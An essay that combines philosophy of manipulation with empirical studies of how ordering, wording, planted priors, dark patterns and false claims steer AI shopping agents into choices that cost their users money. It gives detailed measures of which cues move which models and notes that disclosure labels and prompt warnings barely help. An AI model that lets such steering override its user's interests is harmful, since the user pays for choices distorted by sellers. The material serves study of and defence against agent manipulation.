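# When influencing an AI agent counts as manipulating the person it serves

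## The person, the agent and the influencer

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. People use agents to book travel, send email and, increasingly, to shop. This gives sellers and marketplaces a new way to influence what people buy. They can influence the agent instead of the shopper, sometimes just by changing the order of a list or choosing between two true ways of stating a fact. Philosophers have long discussed when this sort of influence amounts to manipulation, but their examples mostly involve two parties, one who influences and one who chooses. An agent adds a third party, and the older accounts are not enough by themselves to settle whether influencing the agent also manipulates the person who pays.

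The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent chooses or acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) quote the standard American definition, under which the principal and agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and can face penalties for betraying it. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones, because software doesn't agree to anything or face penalties.

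The influencer is a third party, such as a seller or a marketplace, that tries to change what the agent chooses. Steering means changing an agent's choice by any means, whether or not this is manipulation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) separates two groups of third parties that might steer an agent. Attackers feed it hostile instructions. Advertisers, platform operators and tool providers shape its behaviour by ordinary commercial means, such as default settings and contract terms, and may do so legally. The second group raises harder questions about manipulation because much of what it does looks like normal business.

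Disloyalty by the agent's provider is a separate problem. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $450 and for $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. An outside influencer lacks this control over the agent and can influence it only through what it reads.

### How an agent comes to choose

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can write an itinerary, but somebody else has to book the flights. An agent adds a loop in which the program observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps to word a reply, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out what its user might want to say and send the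 answer.

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is a current example. It reached the top of the App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. A user tells it in a chat what she wants. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can then open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for her, and it draws on things she may have mentioned only once. It keeps working after she closes the app. It can pay through the payment service Link, which generates a one-time card so that her real card details stay hidden. It asks her permission before it buys anything, and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that she has to approve each purchase separately, even if she has already linked a shop or stored her card details. OpenAI and others offer competing agents. Some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents, according to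 Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

The approval step is easy to overrate. Meta's executives worry that people who face a request for every small action will start to approve by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The request also appears only after the agent has searched, read and discarded options, so the user is looking at the one it chose. Meta says that Muse keeps a complete record of its actions for the user to inspect, but it is unclear how many people will go through that record when they are only buying a pair of headphones.

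The agent, then, does most of the choosing, and the user's instruction rarely settles the choice. Riedl and Desai describe the same gap when the agent is human. If a principal says "send this by overnight mail" without naming a carrier, the law gives the agent implied authority to pick one, as long as the agent reasonably believes the choice fits what the principal wants. A request for "good headphones" leaves far more open. A software agent fills the gap using its training, its memory of the user and the product listings it sees, and an influencer can try to influence each of these.

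Three routes of influence recur. Ordering is the sequence in which the agent meets the options. Framing is the choice of how to word a fact. A prior is what the agent favours or assumes before it sees the options, whether from training, memory or earlier reading. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that a product's position, which the platform controls, and a single sentence in its listing, which the seller controls, can each change which product a model recommends. They compare such a sentence to a hidden discount. It makes the agent more likely to choose the product, as a lower price would, but the price stays the same and the buyer never sees it.

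### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between two kinds of influence that are easier to describe, one of which is rational persuasion. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains rational persuasion by starting from what a person was already going to do. When it changes her plan, it does so by bringing the plan closer to the facts about how to get what she wants, or by helping her rethink what she wants. If a friend tells a shopper that a pair of headphones hurts after an hour, and she decides against them for that reason, the friend has persuaded her rationally and her choice is as much her own as before.

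The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, understands coercion as the threat or use of force, but allows a somewhat wider sense that includes an employer who threatens to fire anyone who won't work on Saturdays. Coercion tends to be blunt and open. It doesn't trick people, and it usually works only if they notice it.

Sunstein also separates lying from deception. A liar says something he does not believe and intends someone else to believe it. Deception is broader because it includes intentionally causing a false belief by any means, even true statements. An airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and keeps quiet about $100 of fees has deceived its customers without lying.

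A nudge is harder to classify. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) analyses the definition given by Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the term. They define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is laid out that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. By their test, a nudge changes the behaviour of "Humans", who have biases and habits, but would have no effect on "Econs", the perfectly rational choosers of economic theory. Hansen makes this part of the definition, so a nudge must work through people's biases, routines and cognitive limits. This excludes plain factual information and rational argument. Hansen's definition doesn't require good intentions, so a shop that arranges its shelves purely for its own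 profit can still be nudging. By Thaler and Sunstein's test, a model whose choice changes when only the order of the options changes is not an Econ.

Whether nudges manipulate is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree if told of a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The entry responds with the example of a man on a subway train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview, which is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, some product has to come first in a list, but that does not make every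 reason for putting it there acceptable.

Manipulation here means the everyday kind, which the encyclopedia calls ordinary manipulation to distinguish it from the wholesale reprogramming of a mind discussed in debates about free will. Typical examples are guilt trips, flattery, nagging, exaggeration and playing on someone's fears. Defining ordinary manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion would be too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational evidence about how he looks on other days, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating anyone.

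Noggle also distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances. This distinction is less clear when an agent acts for someone. A seller who gets an agent to prefer one product has done something like psychological manipulation to the agent, but the principal may notice only that she has been given a different product to approve.

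### Two questions and four accounts

Disputes about manipulation often mix two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. The encyclopedia separates them in these terms, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise expects a full theory to explain both what "manipulation" means and its moral status.

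Sunstein argues that we should define manipulation first and then judge whether a given case is wrong. He rejects the view, held by some, that "manipulative" is like "cruel", a word that already contains a verdict. A doctor, for example, might manipulate a patient out of a serious health risk and be right to do so. Sunstein's approach also seems better for AI agents, because intuitions about them are less settled and a definition that included wrongness would decide the moral question before anyone had examined the case. It also allows that a seller's choice of words might be harmless manipulation, or that a paid listing might wrong a shopper without manipulating her.

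The answers to these questions still constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. According to the encyclopedia, it follows that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept.

Four accounts bear on influence through an agent:

- On the bypassing-reason account, an influence is manipulative if it gets around the target's rational or conscious deliberation.
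- On the trickery account, it is manipulative if it leads the target into some kind of mistake, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or a bad reason that passes for a good one.
- The harm account is mainly an answer to the evaluation question, and holds that manipulation is wrong because of the damage it does to its target.
- The interests account makes the target's own interests part of the test, as the philosopher Anne Barnhill does when she defines manipulation partly by lapses that are typically not in the target's self-interest.

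The encyclopedia lists another family of accounts, which treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion. These accounts fit nagging and emotional blackmail well, but they hardly apply to a seller who makes no one worse off for refusing.

All of these accounts refer to "the target", which could be either the agent or the person it serves. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation fails to respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. When a seller steers a shopping agent, the seller interferes with the agent's weighing of options, but the person pays. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) offers one reason to connect the two, which is that a person who delegates to an agent is exercising her own autonomy through it. Even so, an account may imply different verdicts about the agent and the person, and it has to address both.

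### Five cases

Ana asks her agent for good headphones. Two pairs fit the request. A costs $130 and B costs $143, but apart from price they would suit Ana equally well. In each of the following cases, the agent picks B and Ana approves the purchase. Without the influencer's move, the agent would have picked A. The company behind the agent has no deal with anyone.

- In the Order case, the marketplace lists B first because B's seller paid for the position.
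- In the Frame case, B's card says "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and A's card says "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".
- In the Prior case, B's maker has spread selected true praise of B, which the agent absorbed before Ana asked for anything.
- In the Facts case, B's seller publishes a complete and true test report in a form that agents read easily.
- In the Lie case, B's seller invents a warranty.

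The questions are whether anyone has manipulated Ana and whether anyone has wronged her. Whether anyone could wrong the agent is a separate question, which depends on whether AI systems have moral status.

Ana pays $13 more than she needed to in all five cases, including the Facts case, so the size of her loss cannot explain any difference in the verdicts.

Order and Frame are presentation-only changes, which alter the sequence or wording but not the stated facts. The wording in the Frame case comes from the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, who tested it on models choosing between pairs of headphones. If nine in ten keep the product, one in ten return it, so the two cards state the same rate. A seller normally writes only its own card, so the case assumes that A's card carries the less flattering phrase for some other reason, such as a template that the marketplace supplies.

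In the Prior case every statement is also true, but B's maker has chosen which truths to spread. According to the encyclopedia, even accurate information might be manipulative because of how it is selected. The influence and the choice also happen at different times in this case, and the maker need not know that Ana exists.

The Facts case looks like rational persuasion, even though its seller wants the sale as much as the others do. The report contains nothing false and omits nothing that matters. It may tip the choice simply because the agent can confirm B's quality and has less information about A, although A is just as good. Someone might still have doubts because the seller wrote the report with software in mind. Few people will hesitate to condemn the Lie case, but on Sunstein's definition, a liar intends *someone* to believe a falsehood. Ana may never read the warranty, and the seller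 may have meant it only for her agent.

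## How ordering, framing and priors change what AI agents choose

The Order and Frame cases assume that a place in a list or a choice of phrase can make an agent pay 10% more for an equally good product. Whether either has that effect depends heavily on the model. The best evidence comes from an audit by Buecheler and colleagues, who measured such effects in money across 113,472 trials in the summer of 2026. They tested seven language models on two kinds of product, headphones and coffee machines.

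### The price of a sentence

In each trial, a model sees two product cards with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One card has an extra sentence, called a cue, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The prompt tells the model that it is a shopping assistant and asks which product it would recommend. The model may answer only "Left" or "Right".

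The researchers first count how often the model picks the product with the cue when the prices are equal. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other, and count again at each step. As the premium grows, the model usually picks the product less often. The price-equivalent is the premium at which it picks the product only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue at a premium of g, then:

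price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The crossing usually falls between two of the tested prices, so the researchers estimate it by drawing a straight line between them. Models tend to favour whichever card comes first, so the cue appears on the first card in half the trials and on the second in the rest. The researchers also switch which of the two products carries the cue. Testing one cue takes 1,152 trials (six product pairs × eight price levels × 24 repetitions).

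Equal-price trials can hide the difference between strong and weak cues, because both can win almost every time. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that served as the audit's reference, picked the best-seller in all 144 equal-price trials. It also picked a product 99% of the time when the extra sentence only mentioned a printed serial number. But it stopped favoring the product with the serial-number sentence when that product cost about 2% more, while it favored the best-seller up to a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. Cues can also rank in the opposite order once price is considered. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of equal-price trials and the keep-or-return wording from the Frame case won 72%, but their price-equivalents are 1.6% and 22.3%.

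Claims about popularity, which psychologists call social proof, had little effect on GPT-4o unless they were strong. "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" 1.3%, while a claim to be the top seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. Sentence length explains little of this, since a claim of 10,000 customers was still worth 10.6% when the other card carried a neutral sentence of similar length. Appeals to authority worked only when the expertise was relevant. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, but one from "audio experts" was worth 1.9%.

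The other models responded quite differently. The table shows the price-equivalents, in percent, that Buecheler and colleagues found for headphones. It includes Jev, which they audited separately because it is a model that returns a choice directly instead of writing text. It leaves out the small Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the first card in about 97% of trials whatever the cards contained.

| Model | 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Few left in stock | "Keep" against "returns" | First position |
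|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 or less | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Nova Micro | over 110 | 1.9 | 1.2 | over 110 | at least 80 |
| Jev | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A price-equivalent depends on both the cue's effect and the model's sensitivity to price, so these figures don't rank the models by susceptibility to cues. Suppose a cue gives a product an advantage of δ, and each percentage point of extra price takes away λ. The model reaches the halfway point when the two effects cancel out, at a premium of δ/λ percent. If the cue has the same δ for two models, but one is half as sensitive to price, that model's price-equivalent will be twice as large.

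To measure each model's sensitivity to price, the researchers offered it two identical products without any cue. When one cost 10% more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet picked it about 1% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35% and Nova Micro 44%. Nova Micro's large figures therefore mostly reflect its low sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet's low figure for experts understates the effect of their recommendations. At equal prices it picked the recommended product 75% of the time, but a small price difference outweighed the recommendation. Scarcity made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose a product, and it picked the one with few left in stock only 19% of the time.

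### Cues that inform and wordings that do not

A large price-equivalent is not always a sign of bias. If 10,000 people have bought a pair of headphones, or experts recommend them, that is some evidence that they are good, and a careful shopper might pay more for them. Buecheler and colleagues therefore treat the figures for such cues as the combined effect of the information and its presentation. They stipulate that every cue is true, and they say their results should be used only with truthful cues.

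Framings leave the facts unchanged, so any effect must come from the wording. The audit tests three. The first gives a figure as "25% of shoppers" on one card and "1 in 4 shoppers" on the other, and the second gives a rating as 4.8 out of 5 or 9.6 out of 10. Neither made any difference to GPT-4o's choice. The third states the same fact in terms of keeping or returning the product, and the more flattering wording was worth a premium of 22.3%. For coffee machines the premium was more than 26%, the highest in the test. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o can evidently treat two forms of a number as equal. It seems to react to whether the sentence is about keeping or returning.

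Someone could defend GPT-4o by arguing that the wording carries indirect information, since sellers usually choose their own words and one who mentions returns may have a reason to. The audit's prompt doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't specify who wrote the cards. In the Frame case, however, the inference would be wrong because A's seller did not choose the wording.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. The researchers had a model rewrite one product description twelve times, keeping the facts and cues the same. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across the versions. The test used only one pair of products, but it suggests that a seller can gain from style alone.

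### What the wording and the position cost Ana

B costs $143 and A costs $130, so B's premium is $13, or 10%. GPT-4o's threshold for the wording in the Frame case is 22.3%, about $29 on a $130 product, so more often than not it would pick B and Ana would pay the extra $13. Claude Sonnet 4.6's threshold for the same wording is 7.6%, or about $10, so it would pick A more often than not.

"Usually" may mean only slightly more than half the time. GPT-4o picked the product with the flattering wording in 72% of trials when prices were equal, so at a 10% premium that share should lie between 50% and 72%. The user would then overpay by an average of $6.50 to about $9.40 per purchase. That is still a large effect, because without the flattering wording GPT-4o paid a 10% premium for an identical product only about 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet isn't necessarily immune, since it could pick the product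 with the flattering wording in 40% of cases and still fall below the 50% threshold.

The figure for Claude Sonnet is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 14.5%, which includes Ana's 10%. The model's thresholds for the six pairs of headphones ranged from zero to above 26%, with a median of 12.5%, so for some pairs it too would usually pick B. GPT-4o's result is firmer because its threshold was at least 18% for every pair, and its overall threshold stayed at 14% or above across four phrasings of the task.

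In the Order case, B has no special wording but is listed first. The audit estimates that first position makes up for a price difference of about $1.30 with GPT-4o and $1.60 with Claude Sonnet, far less than the extra $13 that B costs. With GPT-4o mini it makes up for about $18, so that model would usually choose B, although the interval around the estimate includes $13. With Nova Micro it makes up for much more. If A and B cost the same, position would matter with all of these models, since every model picked the first of two identical cards nearly every time.

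### Position on a page and in time

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online store. Each page showed eight products, taken from Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose something that would suit a typical person. To estimate the effect of each feature separately, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored".

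All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The researchers estimated that if Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

Position affected choices much more here than in the audit. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models are different, but the setting probably matters too. A 10% price difference is hard to miss when two cards differ only in price, but it stands out less on a page of eight different products, where the agent has to weigh many things at once.

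The researchers' statistical model gives an estimate for the Order case on such a page. It assigns each product a score, and the difference between two products' scores determines how many times as often the agent picks one as the other. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and a 10% higher price subtracts 0.155 (1.623 × ln 1.1). If B were in the top row, directly above A, and otherwise differed only in costing 10% more, the agent would pick B about 2.9 times as often as A, because e^(1.224 − 0.155) ≈ 2.9. Headphones were not among the product categories tested, so this is only a rough guide.

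B's seller paid for its position, so the marketplace might label B "Sponsored". The label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label subtracts only 0.135, which would still leave B ahead by about 2.5 to 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would lower the ratio of B to A from about 1.1 to 0.9, just enough to make A the more likely choice. Disclosing a paid position to the agent may therefore do very little to cancel the position's effect, depending on the model.

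When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, products at the top kept most of their advantage. When they also told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price, but some effect of position remained. The effect persisted even when the agents read a plain ranked list of product data with no images, so the visual layout cannot be the whole cause. The bias can also change without warning. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

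The order in which offers arrive can matter even more. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents and place orders. In one test, three identical businesses took turns at each place in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them about equally often wherever they appeared. But every model tested accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, without waiting to compare others.

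This can leave customers worse off. The researchers measured a customer's benefit as the value of getting what she needed minus the price. When they increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early and accept it. A marketplace could recreate the Order case in such a system just by passing on B's offer slightly sooner than A's.

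### Agents and people facing the same nudges

People also respond to position and sales talk, so it matters whether agents respond more. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ABxLab, software that changes a web page before the agent reads it. The agent has two product pages open and must put one product in the cart. The software adds a sentence to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter recommends the product. The researchers used ten such sentences and ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each between the same products.

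On ordinary pairs, which also differed in price and rating, the sentences shifted people's choices by an average of 9.9 percentage points. They shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points and GPT-5's by 13.4. The choices of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini shifted less than people's, by 7.7 and 8.5 points. The gap between agents and people was more consistent for ratings. A higher rating raised o4-mini's chance of choosing a product by 81.2 points, compared with 5 for people.

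When the two products had equal ratings but different prices, the case closest to Ana's choice, the sentences shifted GPT-5's choices by 21.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 43.8. When the prices were also equal, the shifts rose to 53.3 and 55.9 points. The agents seem to decide by rating if they can and then by price, and a promotional sentence has the most influence when the products match on both. The study has no human results for these matched pairs, so it is unclear whether people would show the same increase.

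These averages mix information with presentation. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit and "Final sale" is a real drawback, so an agent that ignored them would serve its user badly. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about pure framing than the audit. It adds to the evidence on order, because most models favoured the product they viewed second when ratings and prices were equal. The audit, by contrast, found a lean towards the first card, so an influencer would need to know both the model and the setting before paying for a position.

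An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), used a game instead of shopping. The player chooses one of several baskets containing unknown numbers of prizes worth different amounts, and can spend points to look inside. In some rounds the game offered one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did. Suggestions at the start of a round had a clearer effect. People accepted 37% of them, and the eight models accepted between 62% and 99%. The models still differed from people when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

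The default often helped the models because it was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o's average score rose from 162.7 to 179.5 points when the game offered a default. An agent that readily accepts defaults can therefore serve its user well if whoever sets them chooses well. In the Order case, the marketplace chose B because B's seller paid, so Ana cannot expect the same benefit.

### Dark patterns and false claims

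A dark pattern is a website design intended to deceive or manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box for express shipping. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks on websites with dark patterns, 100 of them from real sites and the rest generated for the test. In one example, the user asks for a bouquet and the site adds a vase to the order, and the pattern works if the agent buys both.

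The patterns worked on agents in 60 to 79% of attempts at the generated tasks, depending on the model and software, and on people in 31%. On the real sites, they worked on agents in 55 to 71% of attempts and on people in 33%. In versions of the generated tasks without the patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never produced the unwanted result, so the patterns caused the failures. The most effective patterns obstructed the user's preferred option, for instance by hiding information needed to compare prices. Sneaking extra items or costs into an order fooled o3 about as often as it fooled people.

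Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible to dark patterns. Warnings in the prompt and separate models that screen for attacks helped only inconsistently.

Bansal and colleagues got a more encouraging result when businesses in their simulated market made false claims, a test that resembles the Lie case. The claims included invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly held up, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent money to the dishonest businesses. The two studies are hard to reconcile fully because some of the dark patterns also relied on fabricated popularity. At the least, an agent that resists false claims in a product description may still be fooled by a deceptive website.

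### What an agent already favours

There is less evidence about priors. The clearest sign that models start with different preferences comes from the mock store, where Allouah and colleagues showed each model the same eight fitness watches in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it only about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. Since the listings were the same, the difference must come from the models. It may reflect the different weights they give to price, ratings and reviews rather than a preference for Fitbit as a brand.

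This doesn't show that a company can create such a preference, as B's maker does in the Prior case. Two results come closer. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which specially written web pages led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit competing products. As more sellers used the technique, the assistants recommended all of their products less often. The assistants in that research read the pages while answering, whereas the assistant in the Prior case has absorbed the praise before Ana asks.

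Selecting which truths to tell about a product can also change what agents buy. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three quarters of the tests showed no significant change, but in one, a mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. A maker could try many versions and keep the ones that worked. It is unknown whether similar praise would have the same effect if it reached a model through training.

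An assistant's memory of its user is another possible target. None of these experiments altered a stored memory, but one of the ABxLab tests suggests what might happen. Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user to the agent's task. When it described her as someone who highly values expert recommendations, the agents almost always chose the product with the added promotional sentence and paid little attention to price or ratings. When it described her as someone who distrusts experts, the promotional sentence had almost no effect. A remembered preference would probably work in much the same way, so someone who planted a false one could influence many later purchases without changing any listings.

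The same result suggests that Ana could partly protect herself by saying what matters to her. She asked only for "good headphones", which left the agent to decide how much $13 mattered. In the ABxLab test, telling agents that the user was on a tight budget made price dominate their choices. Agents seem to follow a stated preference more reliably than an instruction to ignore position, perhaps because a preference gives them something definite to compare.

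### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and none of the price-equivalents comes from the leading models of late 2026. More recent tests exist, but they mostly measure susceptibility to fraud or general competence. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warns that agents often cannot distinguish real shops from the convincing copies that scammers make with AI. So the Lie case remains realistic, though at least one model withstood a crude version of it.

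Agents also make poor choices when nobody is trying to influence them. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports a Visa test in which agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television. This makes steering harder to detect, because a user who ends up with the wrong product may simply have a bad agent. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried a cost. Ana's instruction was vague too, and a marketplace that wanted to hide a better offer could make that offer's details harder to reach.

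Newer models have improved at simple comparisons. When Allouah and colleagues made one of several identical products 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product only about 9% of the time. Resistance to wording has not improved as steadily. In the audit, the keep-or-return wording was worth no price premium with Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, but was worth 7.6% with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. A September 2026 version of Jev also ignored that wording but would accept a 15.4% premium for a product with over 100,000 customers. Finding out what the Frame case would cost Ana today would require running the audit on the model her agent uses, and again after each update.

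## How influence on an agent can reach the person it serves

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow described a case with three parties, much like a seller, an agent and a shopper. A man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who report that they talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight, and he gets his bed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the admitting officer is replaced by a psychiatrist who knows that Smith is faking, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him when the police ask.

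Rudinow thought it intuitively beyond question that Smith manipulated both the police and the psychiatrist who admitted him, though only the police believed anything false. Ana's agent is like the police, because the influencer influences it directly and someone else bears the result. Ana is harder to place because she is one step removed from the influence, like the psychiatrist, but unlike the psychiatrist, she has not been warned about it.

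### Changing a mind and changing a situation

Rudinow's case contains both kinds of manipulation that Noggle distinguishes. Smith manipulates the police psychologically, by changing what they believe, and the clinic situationally, by leaving it no workable alternative. The political scientist William Riker invented the word "heresthetic" for situational tactics, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering, or redrawing electoral districts to favour one party.

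Riker saw nothing wrong with heresthetic in itself. He defended the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he preferred. Riker argued that no order of voting would have been neutral, so the chairman had no reason to pick one that worked against him. A marketplace could defend its rankings in the same way. Noggle finds the defence less convincing for gerrymandering, because some ways of drawing districts are fairer than others even if none is uniquely correct.

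Noggle also distinguishes two kinds of situational manipulation. In the first, the manipulator changes a decision by changing the circumstances in which it is made, as Smith does with the clinic. Gerrymandering is an example of the second, because it changes who wins without changing anyone's vote. Which kind Ana's case resembles depends on whether she gets to make a decision at all.

Some philosophers would not call either kind manipulation. Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, prefers to reserve the word for certain ways of altering the "internal or subjective features" of someone's choice. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, took a similar view and suggested "maneuvering" or "railroading" for what Rudinow describes. He compared the difference to that between herding sheep and riding a horse. In this usage, Smith manipulated the police and maneuvered the psychiatrist.

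The boundary is blurry. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious of his wife. He changes Othello's surroundings in order to influence his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a criterion like Mills's seems to put Iago's trick on the opposite side from emotional blackmail, which interferes with a person's decision at least as directly. Reordering a list of headphones raises the same difficulty, because it changes both the page and how a reader interprets it.

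An influencer who steers an agent might reach Ana by four routes. Whether the influence is manipulation depends on what the influencer did, not on the route. In the Facts case, the same routes would carry useful information.

### The agent's recommendation misleads her

On the report route, the agent passes the distortion on to Ana as advice:

1. The influencer changes which product the agent picks, by means that have no bearing on which is better for Ana.
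2. The agent presents the product to Ana as its recommendation.
3. Ana takes the recommendation as evidence that the product suits her best, and approves it for that reason.
4. The influencer intends or expects somebody in her position to rely on it.

If all four are true, the influencer has led Ana into a mistake, even if she never reads the product card. People often manipulate each other through intermediaries. A man who tells a colleague a false rumour, knowing that she will repeat it to their boss, has deceived the boss too. The influencer also doesn't need to know who Ana is. Someone who turns a signpost around misleads whoever follows it, so an influencer can mislead a person through an agent even in the Prior case.

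*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* treats third parties who shape agents and agents that steer their own users as separate problems that need different safeguards. The report route combines them, because the seller shapes the agent, which then shapes Ana's decision. This is hard to spot. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that prompts someone to stand up because his vital signs suggest a health risk may be serving him, but the same prompt may be exploitative manipulation if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy his insurer's rules. Similarly, a recommendation of B looks the same to Ana whether it comes from a fair comparison or a paid position.

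Although Ana sees the price and can refuse, influence on the agent can still reach her. She can't weigh B against A, because the agent has already discarded A. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that deciding whether to use something an AI has produced doesn't by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

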